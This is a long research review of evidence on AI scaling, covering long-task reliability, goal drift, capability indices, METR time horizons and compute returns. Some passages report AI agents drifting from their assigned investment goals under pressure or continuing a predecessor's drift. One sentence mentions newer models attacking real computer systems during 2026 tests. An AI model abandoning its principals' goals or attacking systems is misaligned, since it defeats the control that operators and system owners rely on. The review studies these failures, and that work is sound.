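To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with ones they had written and chose what fraction was wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, any fall in accuracy by turn 100 had to come from length. Larger models lost less accuracy this way, and three with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were still almost perfectly accurate at turn 100.

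Accuracy at turn 100 fell when the history contained mistakes, and it fell further as the share of mistakes grew. The team calls this self-conditioning. It affected even the largest models, so scale had nearly solved the problem of length but not this one. The proposed explanation is that pretraining rewards a model for continuing a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong sums most likely continues with another. Larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including bad ones.

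This is the most relevant controlled result for the pessimistic thesis, because it identifies a source of instability that size alone didn't remove. However, turning on reasoning removed it in the models the team tested. Qwen3 models with reasoning on kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

The researchers suggest two reasons. RL may have trained the models to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern. The software also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model works out each new turn from scratch. Deleting earlier turns from the history also helped models without reasoning. Telling them to check their own work didn't fully solve the problem.

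Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. The team measured the longest list of words each model could add up in one turn correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words when they had to answer without reasoning first.

| Model with reasoning | Longest list at 80% accuracy | Implied errors per 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 |
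| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 5 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 19 |

The last column comes from the chain model. Under this model, the gap between the best and worst results corresponds to a difference of about 18 errors per 10,000 steps, which a short test would probably miss.

The developers of these models don't publish their sizes, so the comparison can't show how much of GPT-5's lead came from scale. Sinha and colleagues also say that success on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. An ordinary program could add up the numbers perfectly, and a real project rarely comes with a complete list of steps.

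### When the mistake outlasts its record

In the running-total task, the only trace of a mistake is a number in the text. But if an agent deletes the wrong file, the file stays deleted even after the record of the mistake is removed. *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (2026) separates the record of a mistake from its effects and reports, in its title, that removing the record does harm when the effects remain. Deleting old turns, which worked for sums, could therefore leave an agent unaware of damage it needs to repair.

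Whether models fail also depends on what they have to carry forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used the same sizes of Qwen3 and found that models could keep a written counter that went up by one each turn, whereas they had failed to keep the running total, which needs a lookup and a two-digit addition each time. Length alone therefore didn't cause the failures.

In more realistic tasks, a mistake can spread even if the model doesn't become more error-prone. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on data analysis over many turns and sorts their failures by cause. Failures specific to long tasks made up 52% of the total for GPT-5.4 and 69% for the open model Kimi K2.6. The most common of these were cascade errors, in which the current step is correct but starts from a wrong earlier result. Forgetting earlier information was less common.

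An agent can't fix a cascade error by reasoning more carefully about the current step, because nothing is wrong with that step. It has to go back and check work it has already accepted. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, reports a hypothesis, not yet established, that this may get harder as models improve. Stronger models would make fewer errors, but the remaining ones would lie deeper in the structure of the work, where self-correction is less likely to find them. If so, outside checks such as software tests would become more valuable as models improve.

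### Drift inside the model

Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, looked for drift in a model's internal activity instead of its answers. They tested nine open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters and recorded three signals as each model wrote:

- **Attention to the prompt**, meaning how much weight the last layer gives to the original instructions.
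- **Embedding drift**, the distance between the model's current internal state and its state at the end of the prompt.
- **Entropy**, here the model's uncertainty about the next token. The researchers treat values between 3.8 and 5.0 as healthy.

The Fatigue Index combines penalties for attention (weighted 40%), drift (25%) and entropy (35%), each between 0 and 1. The index rises as a passage gets longer and is higher for repetitive passages.

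The paper concludes that embedding drift grows at about the same rate in models of all sizes, and that larger models differ by "maintaining coherence while drifting". Its figures support this only loosely. The rates run from about zero for a 7-billion-parameter Falcon model to 0.72 for the 3-billion-parameter BLOOM, and only five of the nine fall between 0.08 and 0.14, the range the paper gives for most models. The figures show no clear trend with size, which is a weaker finding than a constant rate.

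The evidence that larger models stay coherent is weaker still. Average entropy was below the healthy range for all nine models, and the lowest value, 0.31, came from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which had collapsed into stock refusals. The models also came from different developers and had different training data, so they differed in more than size.

Embedding drift isn't necessarily a fault, either. A model's internal state has to change as it writes to predict different words at the end of a sentence than at the beginning. The paper presents the index mainly as a detector of repetitive text, not of factual errors or abandoned instructions, and tests it on passages of at most 120 tokens (about 90 words), which are too short to show what happens to an agent after several hours.

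Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) asked in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* how well a model's beliefs hold up alongside other claims it accepts. If a model strongly supports "Oslo is in Norway" but also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Norway is more fragile than its support for that claim alone would suggest.

The researchers train a small classifier to read from a model's internal state whether the model treats a statement as true, false or neither. They then put a believed statement, P, after each other statement, x, that the model doesn't reject, in the form "Given x, P". The stability of P is the fraction of these combinations in which support for P stays above a threshold. A belief that survives 880 of 1,000 combinations has a stability of 0.88.

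Across 12 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the stability of the models' beliefs depended heavily on the subject. The typical model's stability averaged 0.88 for the locations of cities, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines. Some of the smallest models were less stable than larger models from the same family, especially about medicines. But stability was not consistently related to the number of parameters or layers across subjects.

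The measure has some connection to behaviour. The team paired beliefs that a model supported equally strongly and had a simulated user challenge them three times. On average, the less stable beliefs changed more in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, though the result was statistically clear in only 11 of those. Dies and colleagues also warn that high stability isn't always desirable, since a model that refuses to give up a false belief is also stable. Their study therefore provides some evidence about how easily a user could sway a model, but not about whether the model would drift by itself during a long task.

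### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Goal drift is closer to what people fear from agents that work alone. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put models in charge of a simulated investment fund and gave each a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it owned. News reports and emails from unhappy colleagues then pushed the agent towards making more profit instead. None of these messages told it to change its instructions.

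The researchers compared the share of its budget that the agent invested according to its goal with and without this pressure. An agent that invested 80% without pressure and 60% with it would have a drift score of 0.2. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and all four drifted to some degree. When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Explicitly telling the agent to ignore everything else greatly reduced the drift, especially in the more capable models. With extra software support, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting.

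The drift also grew when agents first had to spend longer on a temporary goal. As the context grew longer, agents became more likely to repeat the pattern of their earlier actions. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the earlier actions were correct when the agents took them.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Under the same kind of pressure, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 steps. Only GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, still drifted.

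In a further test, GPT-4o mini drifted for 30 steps before a newer model took over. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning generally continued in the wrong direction. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but had trouble getting back to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer version where the goal changed partway through, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully every time. Many of the others invested new money correctly but failed to sell the shares they had inherited.

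A model's own history could also mislead it. When the researchers reversed the goal in the instructions after 15 steps, Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept following the old goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched to the new one, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

These results suggest that if a company uses a cheap model for routine work and switches to a better one when the work gets difficult, the better model may continue the cheap model's mistakes. They don't suggest that drift grows with size, since the newer models resisted direct pressure that had affected all the older ones. GPT-5-mini also recovered well in the first handover test, while Qwen3-235B, with 235 billion parameters, did not. The models' different training methods may well explain more than size does.

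Menon and colleagues ran each trading experiment only ten times, and some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini kept perfectly to its goal only after the researchers explicitly told it to use its whole budget, including the shares it already held. In a second simulation, in which agents decided the order of patients in an emergency room, taking over another agent's history had a different effect than in the trading experiments.

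### How far the results carry to models of late 2026

The studies cover very different lengths of work and ranges of size.

| Study | What it measured | Models | Longest work tested | Difference between models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hägele and colleagues | Share of error due to inconsistency | Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters, and three of undisclosed size | One question or software repair | Lower share with size on easy questions, level or higher on the hardest |
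| Sinha and colleagues | Correct updates to a running total | 4 billion to about 1 trillion parameters | 100 turns, or 2,176 steps in one turn | Larger models last longer but still copy their mistakes unless they reason |
| Marwah and colleagues | Movement of the internal state | 1 to 13 billion parameters | 120 tokens | No clear trend with size |
| Dies and colleagues | Whether beliefs survive alongside others | 3 to 72 billion parameters | Single statements | No consistent trend with size |
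| Arike and colleagues | Investment against the goal | Four of undisclosed size | More than 100,000 tokens | Large differences between models |
| Menon and colleagues | Investment against the goal | Qwen3-235B, and others of undisclosed size | About 50 steps | Newer models resist pressure, but many inherit drift |

Only the running-total experiments directly measured how model size affects the length of tasks a model can complete, and they found that larger models completed longer tasks. Chakrabarti's larger models also made fewer unsupported claims at the end of long answers, although they had deteriorated faster.

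The experiments that systematically varied model size used models from 2025 or earlier, most of them much smaller than frontier models. Their results on self-conditioning without reasoning apply least to late 2026, since frontier models now normally reason before they act. Reasoning doesn't protect models completely, as the handovers to Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed, and it doesn't help with every difficulty in long tasks. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested whether models could choose between two ways to continue a project when the better choice depended on work still to come. Accuracy fell as that later work got longer. Raising the reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for GPT-5.6 Sol and raised it by 2.2 points for GPT-5.6 Luna.

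The newest models still do worse on longer tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for simulated 3D worlds in which each stage must trigger the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (run in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool) scored about a fifth as high at 13 steps as they did on short tasks.

A fall of that size could happen without drift. In the chain model, a constant 13% chance of failure per step would cut the success rate to a fifth over 12 steps. To establish drift, researchers would have to show that steps fail more often late in a task than the same steps do at the start.

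GPT-6 Astra's performance declined much less inside OpenAI's coding tool, Codex CLI, than on its own. The model was the same, so the software around it accounted for much of the difference. Tests of a model by itself may therefore exaggerate how quickly it fails in the products people use. Separating the effect of scale from other changes would require comparing several sizes of a late-2026 model on identical long tasks with the same tools, and no published experiment has yet done this.

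## Released models: capability measured against compute

Controlled experiments use far less compute than the largest training runs, so the models that developers release are the closest thing to a test of scaling at full size. By most measures, their capabilities have risen faster since 2024 than before. This does not by itself show a return to compute, because while developers were building larger clusters, they also changed their training methods, their data and the amount of computation used for each answer.

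### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

A single benchmark is informative only while models get some of it right and some of it wrong. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets round this by combining more than fifty benchmarks into one score per model. It gives each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and each model a capability C:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI fits all of these numbers together. Models that took several of the same tests link the easy benchmarks to the hard ones.

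On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model with a capability of 140 should score 12%, one at 150 should score 50%, one at 160 should score 88% and one at 170 should score 98%. Going from 160 to 170 adds only ten percentage points to the score, although the index counts it as the same gain in capability as going from 150 to 160. Someone watching only this benchmark would see scores level off even if capability kept rising at the same rate.

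The index's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and the index has no maximum. The index also has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models (models anyone can download) do this more aggressively.

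### The record since 2024

| Date | Best model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 126.2 |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 130.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 |

All but the last value come from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026. In that data, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Among models without this ability, the best score rose by 6 points a year. Claude Fable 5 scored within a point of the 14-point-a-year trend line.

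The November value comes from Globaia, a site that charts Epoch AI's data. The trend line predicted about 168 for that month, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so Claude Fable 5.2 is at the top of the range. In mid-August, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 for two months, and the record had fallen towards the bottom of its predicted range. Gaps of a few months between records and single large jumps are therefore weak evidence that scores have plateaued or accelerated. Epoch AI also refits the whole index as new results arrive, which can move old scores by several points. Globaia's chart has GPT-4 at 122, not 126.

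It isn't settled when the faster growth began or how general it is. An earlier Epoch AI analysis dated a 90% acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. If that date is right, reasoning can't be the whole explanation. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI found that three of four measures were best described by two separate trends, with the trend for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the other. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration.

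### The 50% time horizon and where it stops working

METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives a model the same tasks, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50% horizon is the human time at which that curve crosses 50%.

In December 2024 the best available model, o1, had a horizon of 41 minutes, according to Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025). A year later GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached 2 hours 53 minutes. Globaia's chart of METR's data shows the best model at about 17 hours by April 2026, with a doubling time of 129 days since 2023.

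The first two figures come from an older set of tasks, and the choice of tasks affects the result. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old tasks and 5 hours 20 minutes on the set METR introduced in January 2026. That difference is small compared with a 25-fold rise in 16 months.

METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, too few of which are long. Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the April figure, is already past that point, and METR reports its time horizon as "at least 16 hours". When Claude Opus 4.5 came out, METR thought the upper end of its error range, more than 20 hours, was probably noise from limited data, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* criticized the test for covering only 14 samples. With 14 tasks, a model whose true success rate is 50% will often score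 anywhere between 25% and 75%. The time horizon therefore can't show whether growth has slowed or sped up since the spring of 2026.

Until then, METR's time horizon agreed closely with the ECI. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the horizon. A gain of 14 points a year therefore implies a doubling every 130 days, almost exactly the rate on METR's tasks. Both measures rely heavily on work that a computer can score, so they could be wrong in the same way. METR's 80% horizons are more relevant to whether people can rely on these systems.

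### Three hard tests

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025 with 50 problems, the best model solved about 5%. Epoch AI later found errors in the benchmark and issued a corrected set with 43 Tier 4 problems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which announced the company's September 2026 model, reports a score of 98%, or 42 of the 43 problems. The two scores are from different versions of the benchmark, but a correction of that size can't account for the rise.

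The choice of software around the model mattered much more on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored 0.5% around the time of the benchmark's release in March 2026, and OpenAI reports 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize, which runs the test, confirmed that score, but only with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The same model scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard set-up, which is the fair comparison with the launch score and still a very large gain in six months.

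Neither test can measure much further progress once a model scores near 100%. The Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents paid freelance projects such as design and data work, still has room for higher scores. When the test appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a top score of 41.3%, at a high-effort setting, and scores between 18% and 21% for the other models listed. These are the developer's own figures.

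### How high a given amount of compute can reach

Unlike these trends, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures capability against compute. The researchers collected about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models from public leaderboards and tested more than 2,000 further models themselves. They used these results to study how well the best models perform on six benchmarks for a given amount of pretraining compute.

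They didn't draw a line through the average model, because many people fine-tune open models badly. They estimated the score that 98% of models with a given compute fall below, and called this the capability boundary. It follows an S-shaped curve:

boundary = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + βz)))

In this formula, z is the logarithm of pretraining compute, y₀ is the score of the weakest models, L is the most that compute can add, and a and β set where the rise happens and how steep it is. If y₀ is 10%, L is 50%, the midpoint is at 10²³ FLOP and β is 2, the boundary is 16% at 10²² FLOP, 35% at 10²³, 54% at 10²⁴ and 59% at 10²⁵. The first two tenfold increases add 19 points each, and the third adds 5.

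The team split the leaderboard models into four periods between mid-2022 and March 2025, fitted the curve to each of the first three, and tested each fit on models from the following period. On four benchmarks (two of expert knowledge and two of reasoning), the share of new models below the old boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%, so newer training methods had hardly raised the scores achievable with a given amount of compute. On competition mathematics, the boundary kept rising, and more than the intended 2% of newer models scored above the old one. The boundary shifted less on a test of following instructions. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the estimated boundary was 54% for competition mathematics and 42% for GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

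At face value, this study is the best evidence for saturation among released models, but its design weakens that reading. It found that on the stable benchmarks, more compute helps less and less, and better methods don't make up for it. The researchers chose a curve that has to level off, so they partly assumed a ceiling, although this S-shaped curve predicted later models' performance slightly better than a more flexible curve that also levels off. Their compute figure covers only the original model's pretraining and leaves out RL and inference.

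The scoring method may matter most. On the leaderboard whose procedure the paper followed, the four stable benchmarks are multiple-choice tests, scored by which listed option the model rates most likely, so the model can't reason in writing. On the mathematics and instruction tests, it writes out an answer. The boundary may therefore have stayed put on exactly the tests where written reasoning, the main improvement of the period, couldn't raise scores. The 42% on GPQA is a limit on answering without written reasoning, which is not how current models normally work.

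### The case from small models

In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who formerly led the AI company Cohere's research laboratory, draws a different conclusion from open models. She argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, because small new models keep outperforming much larger old ones. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon with 180 billion, and Cohere's Aya 23 with 8 billion outperforms BLOOM with 176 billion. She attributes these gains to better data, training on the output of stronger models, better fine-tuning and more computation at inference. If these improve performance more than size does, a laboratory that only builds larger models is wasting its money.

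The ECI scores are consistent with the first of these comparisons, with Llama 3 8B at 116.3 and Falcon 180B at 111.7, but their error ranges overlap. Falcon has 22 times as many parameters, but its developers trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, Falcon took only about five times as much compute. Part of the apparent gain from better methods therefore comes from training a smaller model on more data, an approach whose value Chinchilla had already shown in 2022.

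Whether small new models catch up with large old ones also depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues found that on some tasks, models quickly reach a fixed ceiling that depends on their size, while on others, above all mathematics, the ceiling keeps rising. Benchmarks weighted towards mathematics would therefore support Hooker, while those weighted towards factual knowledge would make size look indispensable. This fits the argument that arbitrary facts have to be memorised one by one, which takes up parameters.

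Her comparisons are also between an old large model and a new small one. At any single date, the best models are still well ahead of the small ones. In April 2026, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters scored 145 on the ECI, higher than o1 had scored 16 months earlier. GPT-5.5 Pro, released the same month, scored 162. The small model was 17 points behind, which is more than a year of progress at 14 points a year.

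### Holding the recipe fixed

A fairer test of returns to compute compares models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way at the same time. Meta's Llama families come closest, because Meta trained every size within a family on about the same amount of text. Within a family, training compute is therefore roughly proportional to parameter count.

| Comparison | Increase in compute | Gain in ECI | Gain per tenfold increase |
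|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 to 70 billion | 10 times | 15.2 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | 8.8 times | 10.1 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 to 405 billion | 5.8 times | 3.5 | 5 |

Returns diminish quite steeply here, but the published Chinchilla formula predicts nearly the same pattern. With the training text fixed at 15 trillion tokens, going from 8 to 70 billion parameters should lower the loss by 0.091, and going from 70 to 405 billion should lower it by another 0.038. The first improvement is 2.4 times as large as the second by the formula and 2.9 times as large by the index. The error ranges of the two larger models overlap, so the data can't distinguish these ratios. For these models, the scaling law still held in July 2024, but by then it predicted only small gains from adding parameters while training on the same text.

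Later improvements in training raised the score by a little over half as much as the extra parameters had. Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released in December 2024, scored 127.4. That was 2 points above the Llama 3.1 model of the same size and 1.5 points below the 405-billion-parameter model.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model, scored 137.6 on the ECI, about 8 points above the previous version of GPT-4o and 2 points above the trend for models without reasoning. Yet its reception in early 2025 seemed to confirm that scaling had stopped working.

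GPT-4.5 disappointed because reasoning models had overtaken it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days earlier, scored 141.8 with reasoning, and o1 had scored 142.7 two months before. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1, which also doesn't use extended reasoning, is much cheaper to run and scored 137.5. OpenAI hasn't said whether it used GPT-4.5 to help train GPT-4.1. If it did, some of the return on GPT-4.5's large training run came through GPT-4.1.

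GPT-5 followed in August 2025 with a score of 150, more than 12 points above GPT-4.5. That September, Epoch AI argued that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. RL was then a small part of most training budgets, so a given amount of compute improved a model more when used for RL than for a larger pretraining run. Epoch AI expected this advantage to be temporary, because once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, a developer can't keep multiplying RL compute without greatly increasing the total. It thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5.

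GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 show that capability can rise a long way while training compute falls. They don't show that pretraining had stopped working, because nobody outside OpenAI knows what the GPT-5 recipe would have achieved on a model the size of GPT-4.5. But since capability can keep rising over time even when the return to pretraining alone has become unattractive, a chart of that rise can't refute the claim that those returns are falling.

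### Gains that have to be paid for at every use

Ord has argued that most of the recent gains come from inference rather than training. After RL, a model reasons both better and for longer. To separate the two effects, Ord compared scores at equal lengths of reasoning and found that training itself brought a modest improvement, while most of the gain came from letting the model write far more before it answered. A developer pays for better training once, but longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task.

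Epoch AI's table allows a rough check, because it includes pairs of models that share the same pretraining or the same size.

| What changed | ECI before | ECI after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3: newer training after pretraining, no extended reasoning | 133.1 | 137.1 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1: RL and long reasoning | 133.1 | 139.7 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025: direct answers against reasoning | 139.0 | 144.8 | 5.7 |
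| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.2 Pro: more compute per question | 153.3 | 155.1 | 1.8 |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.5 Pro: more compute per question | 158.7 | 161.7 | 3.0 |

Learning to reason added about 6 points, as much as models without it gained in a year. That supports Ord's view of the first generation of reasoning models, although these pairs can't separate better reasoning from longer reasoning. But each developer could make this gain only once. The frontier has risen by about 20 points since o1, and the extra computation in the Pro versions accounts for 2 or 3 of them. The standard versions may also have come to reason for longer with each release, in which case extra computation accounts for more of the rise. The index doesn't record how many tokens a model used, so how much more is unknown.

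In February 2026 Epoch AI responded to Ord's point about cost, arguing that the burden of long reasoning doesn't last because later, smaller models reach the same performance much more cheaply. In one example from the index, OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 in April 2025, and GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest model in its range, scored 146.3 eleven months later.

In *The Price of Progress* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues compared the prices of running benchmarks on current and past models and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that needs a hundred times as many tokens as before would return to its old price in two to three years. After excluding the effects of competition between sellers and cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms lowered the price by about a factor of 3 a year.

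The paper also supports part of Ord's complaint. Gundlach and colleagues point out that much of the progress on hard benchmarks came from using models that cost more to run, so record scores overstate what a customer gets for a fixed sum. Epoch AI is right that the price of any fixed level of capability soon falls, but a company that always wants the best model has to keep paying for the newest and longest reasoning.

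### Algorithms, compute and METR's visit to Anthropic

A common way to divide progress between physical compute and algorithms starts from effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Suppose physical compute grows fivefold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold, and capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. Effective compute then grows 15-fold a year, and physical compute accounts for about 59% of the progress. If algorithmic efficiency also grew fivefold, the split would be even. The split is hard to determine because estimates of algorithmic efficiency are uncertain and because researchers need compute to find better algorithms.

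The most direct evidence on this split comes from November 2026. METR's staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks, with access to internal data, employee interviews and unreleased models' scores. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to redact "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a ratio as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, scores had risen by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since then, a ratio of 1.9 (95% range 1.5 to 2.8).

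METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR guesses that about 80% of the speed-up comes from Anthropic's researchers using AI in their work, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

METR's statement is consistent with compute still mattering, because it is about the change in speed. Training compute could have kept growing at its old rate and contributing as much as before. The claim is still a strong one. By the arithmetic above, doubling the pace while physical compute kept growing fivefold a year would require effective compute to grow 225-fold a year instead of 15-fold, and the algorithmic factor to rise from 3 to 45. Either AI assistance has made research far more productive, or the index no longer tracks effective compute as it used to, perhaps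 because RL raises benchmark scores with less compute than pretraining did.

The estimate has several weak points:

- **The benchmarks.** The index is made up of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, as METR acknowledges in the account by Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also thinks that growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio.
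- **The comparison group.** With other developers' models included, the ratio falls to 1.4. If Anthropic trailed its rivals in 2025, some of its speed-up was catching up. If its rivals had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks, 1.4 is too low.
- **Choices in the analysis.** The ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR did the calculation, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).
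- **A single step.** In Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone could also fit one jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no change of pace before or after. He thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

The last point matters most for returns to compute. If one unusually large training run produced the jump, METR is crediting AI assistance with a gain that came from scale. Globaia reports that the newsletter Scheme takes this possibility seriously and would in that case put the real speed-up at 1.2 to 1.5.

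Epoch AI's public scores give some independent support for a faster pace at Anthropic. The company's models gained about 13 points a year between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. They then gained about 22 points a year until Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which is 1.7 times as fast. However, Anthropic's best model was 3 points behind GPT-5 in September 2025, and the company held the record by June 2026, so part of the later gain was catching up.

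Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with much of the report. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, he wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much". METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next twelve months. It added that its view of these limits had changed several times during the visit and that it had no confidence in the conclusion.

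### The missing compute figures

Measuring returns at today's frontier requires dividing the gain in capability by the increase in compute behind it, which outsiders can't do for 2026. Searches found no documented public estimate of the training compute of any closed frontier model released this year, including GPT-6 Astra and the Claude Fable models. A few commentators have guessed at figures from a company's total chip supply, but these guesses depend on how the company divides its chips between training, research and serving customers, which it doesn't disclose. In November 2026 Globaia still listed a publicly announced training run above 10²⁷ FLOP as something to watch for.

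The same curve of capability against time can reflect strong or weak returns to compute, depending on how much training compute grew. Suppose the best score rises by 14 points in a year. If developers used ten times as much training compute as the year before, that gain would be close to the best that the Llama families got from a tenfold increase at much smaller sizes. If they used a hundred times as much, each tenfold increase would have brought only 7 points, less than half of that best figure.

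## Deployed models: reliability, misconduct and withheld releases

A company that leaves a model to work alone needs to know how often it will fail and how much damage it might do, and capability scores don't measure either. Newer models complete longer tasks and break fewer rules in most tests, but their performance on the same job still varies from one attempt to the next. In 2026, several newer models attacked real computer systems during tests, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their training as a result.

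### The gap between 50% and 80% success

Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes on METR's original tasks, but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models', according to The Decoder.

The shorter horizon is about 9% of the longer one. Ord's half-life model predicts 32%, or 93 minutes. Even with the falling failure rate he later adopted, the prediction would be about 43 minutes.

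A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce the gap between Opus 4.5's 50% and 80% horizons, so the gap doesn't by itself show that the model had learned to take on bigger jobs without becoming more dependable. Suppose an agent fails at a constant rate within every task, with a half-life of 20 hours on 60% of tasks and 30 minutes on the other 40%. Its 50% horizon across all tasks would be 5 hours 16 minutes and its 80% horizon 28 minutes, close to the figures for Opus 4.5. On the easy tasks alone, its 80% horizon would be more than six hours, so a customer who could recognise those tasks in advance could trust it with most of a day's work.

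Opus 4.5's successes suggest that difficulty did vary in this way. According to a comment under the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, the model succeeded on a quarter of the tasks that take people two to four hours but on about half of those that take four to sixteen, so something other than length must have made the shorter tasks hard.

METR's method can't represent such a pattern because it derives both horizons from a single smooth curve, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. The curve through Opus 4.5's two horizons gives a 57% success rate on three-hour tasks, more than twice what the model achieved on tasks of about that length. The commenter also wondered whether a few failures on tasks shorter than a minute had lowered the 80% horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had solved all of those tasks.

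The small number of long tasks also made the 50% horizon uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval that began at 1 hour 49 minutes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a larger set of tasks, including 31 that take eight hours or longer, up from 14. The kind of work matters even more than the number of tasks. METR (2026) reported that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when models had to operate a computer by looking at the screen, which would reduce a horizon of nearly five hours to between three and seven minutes.

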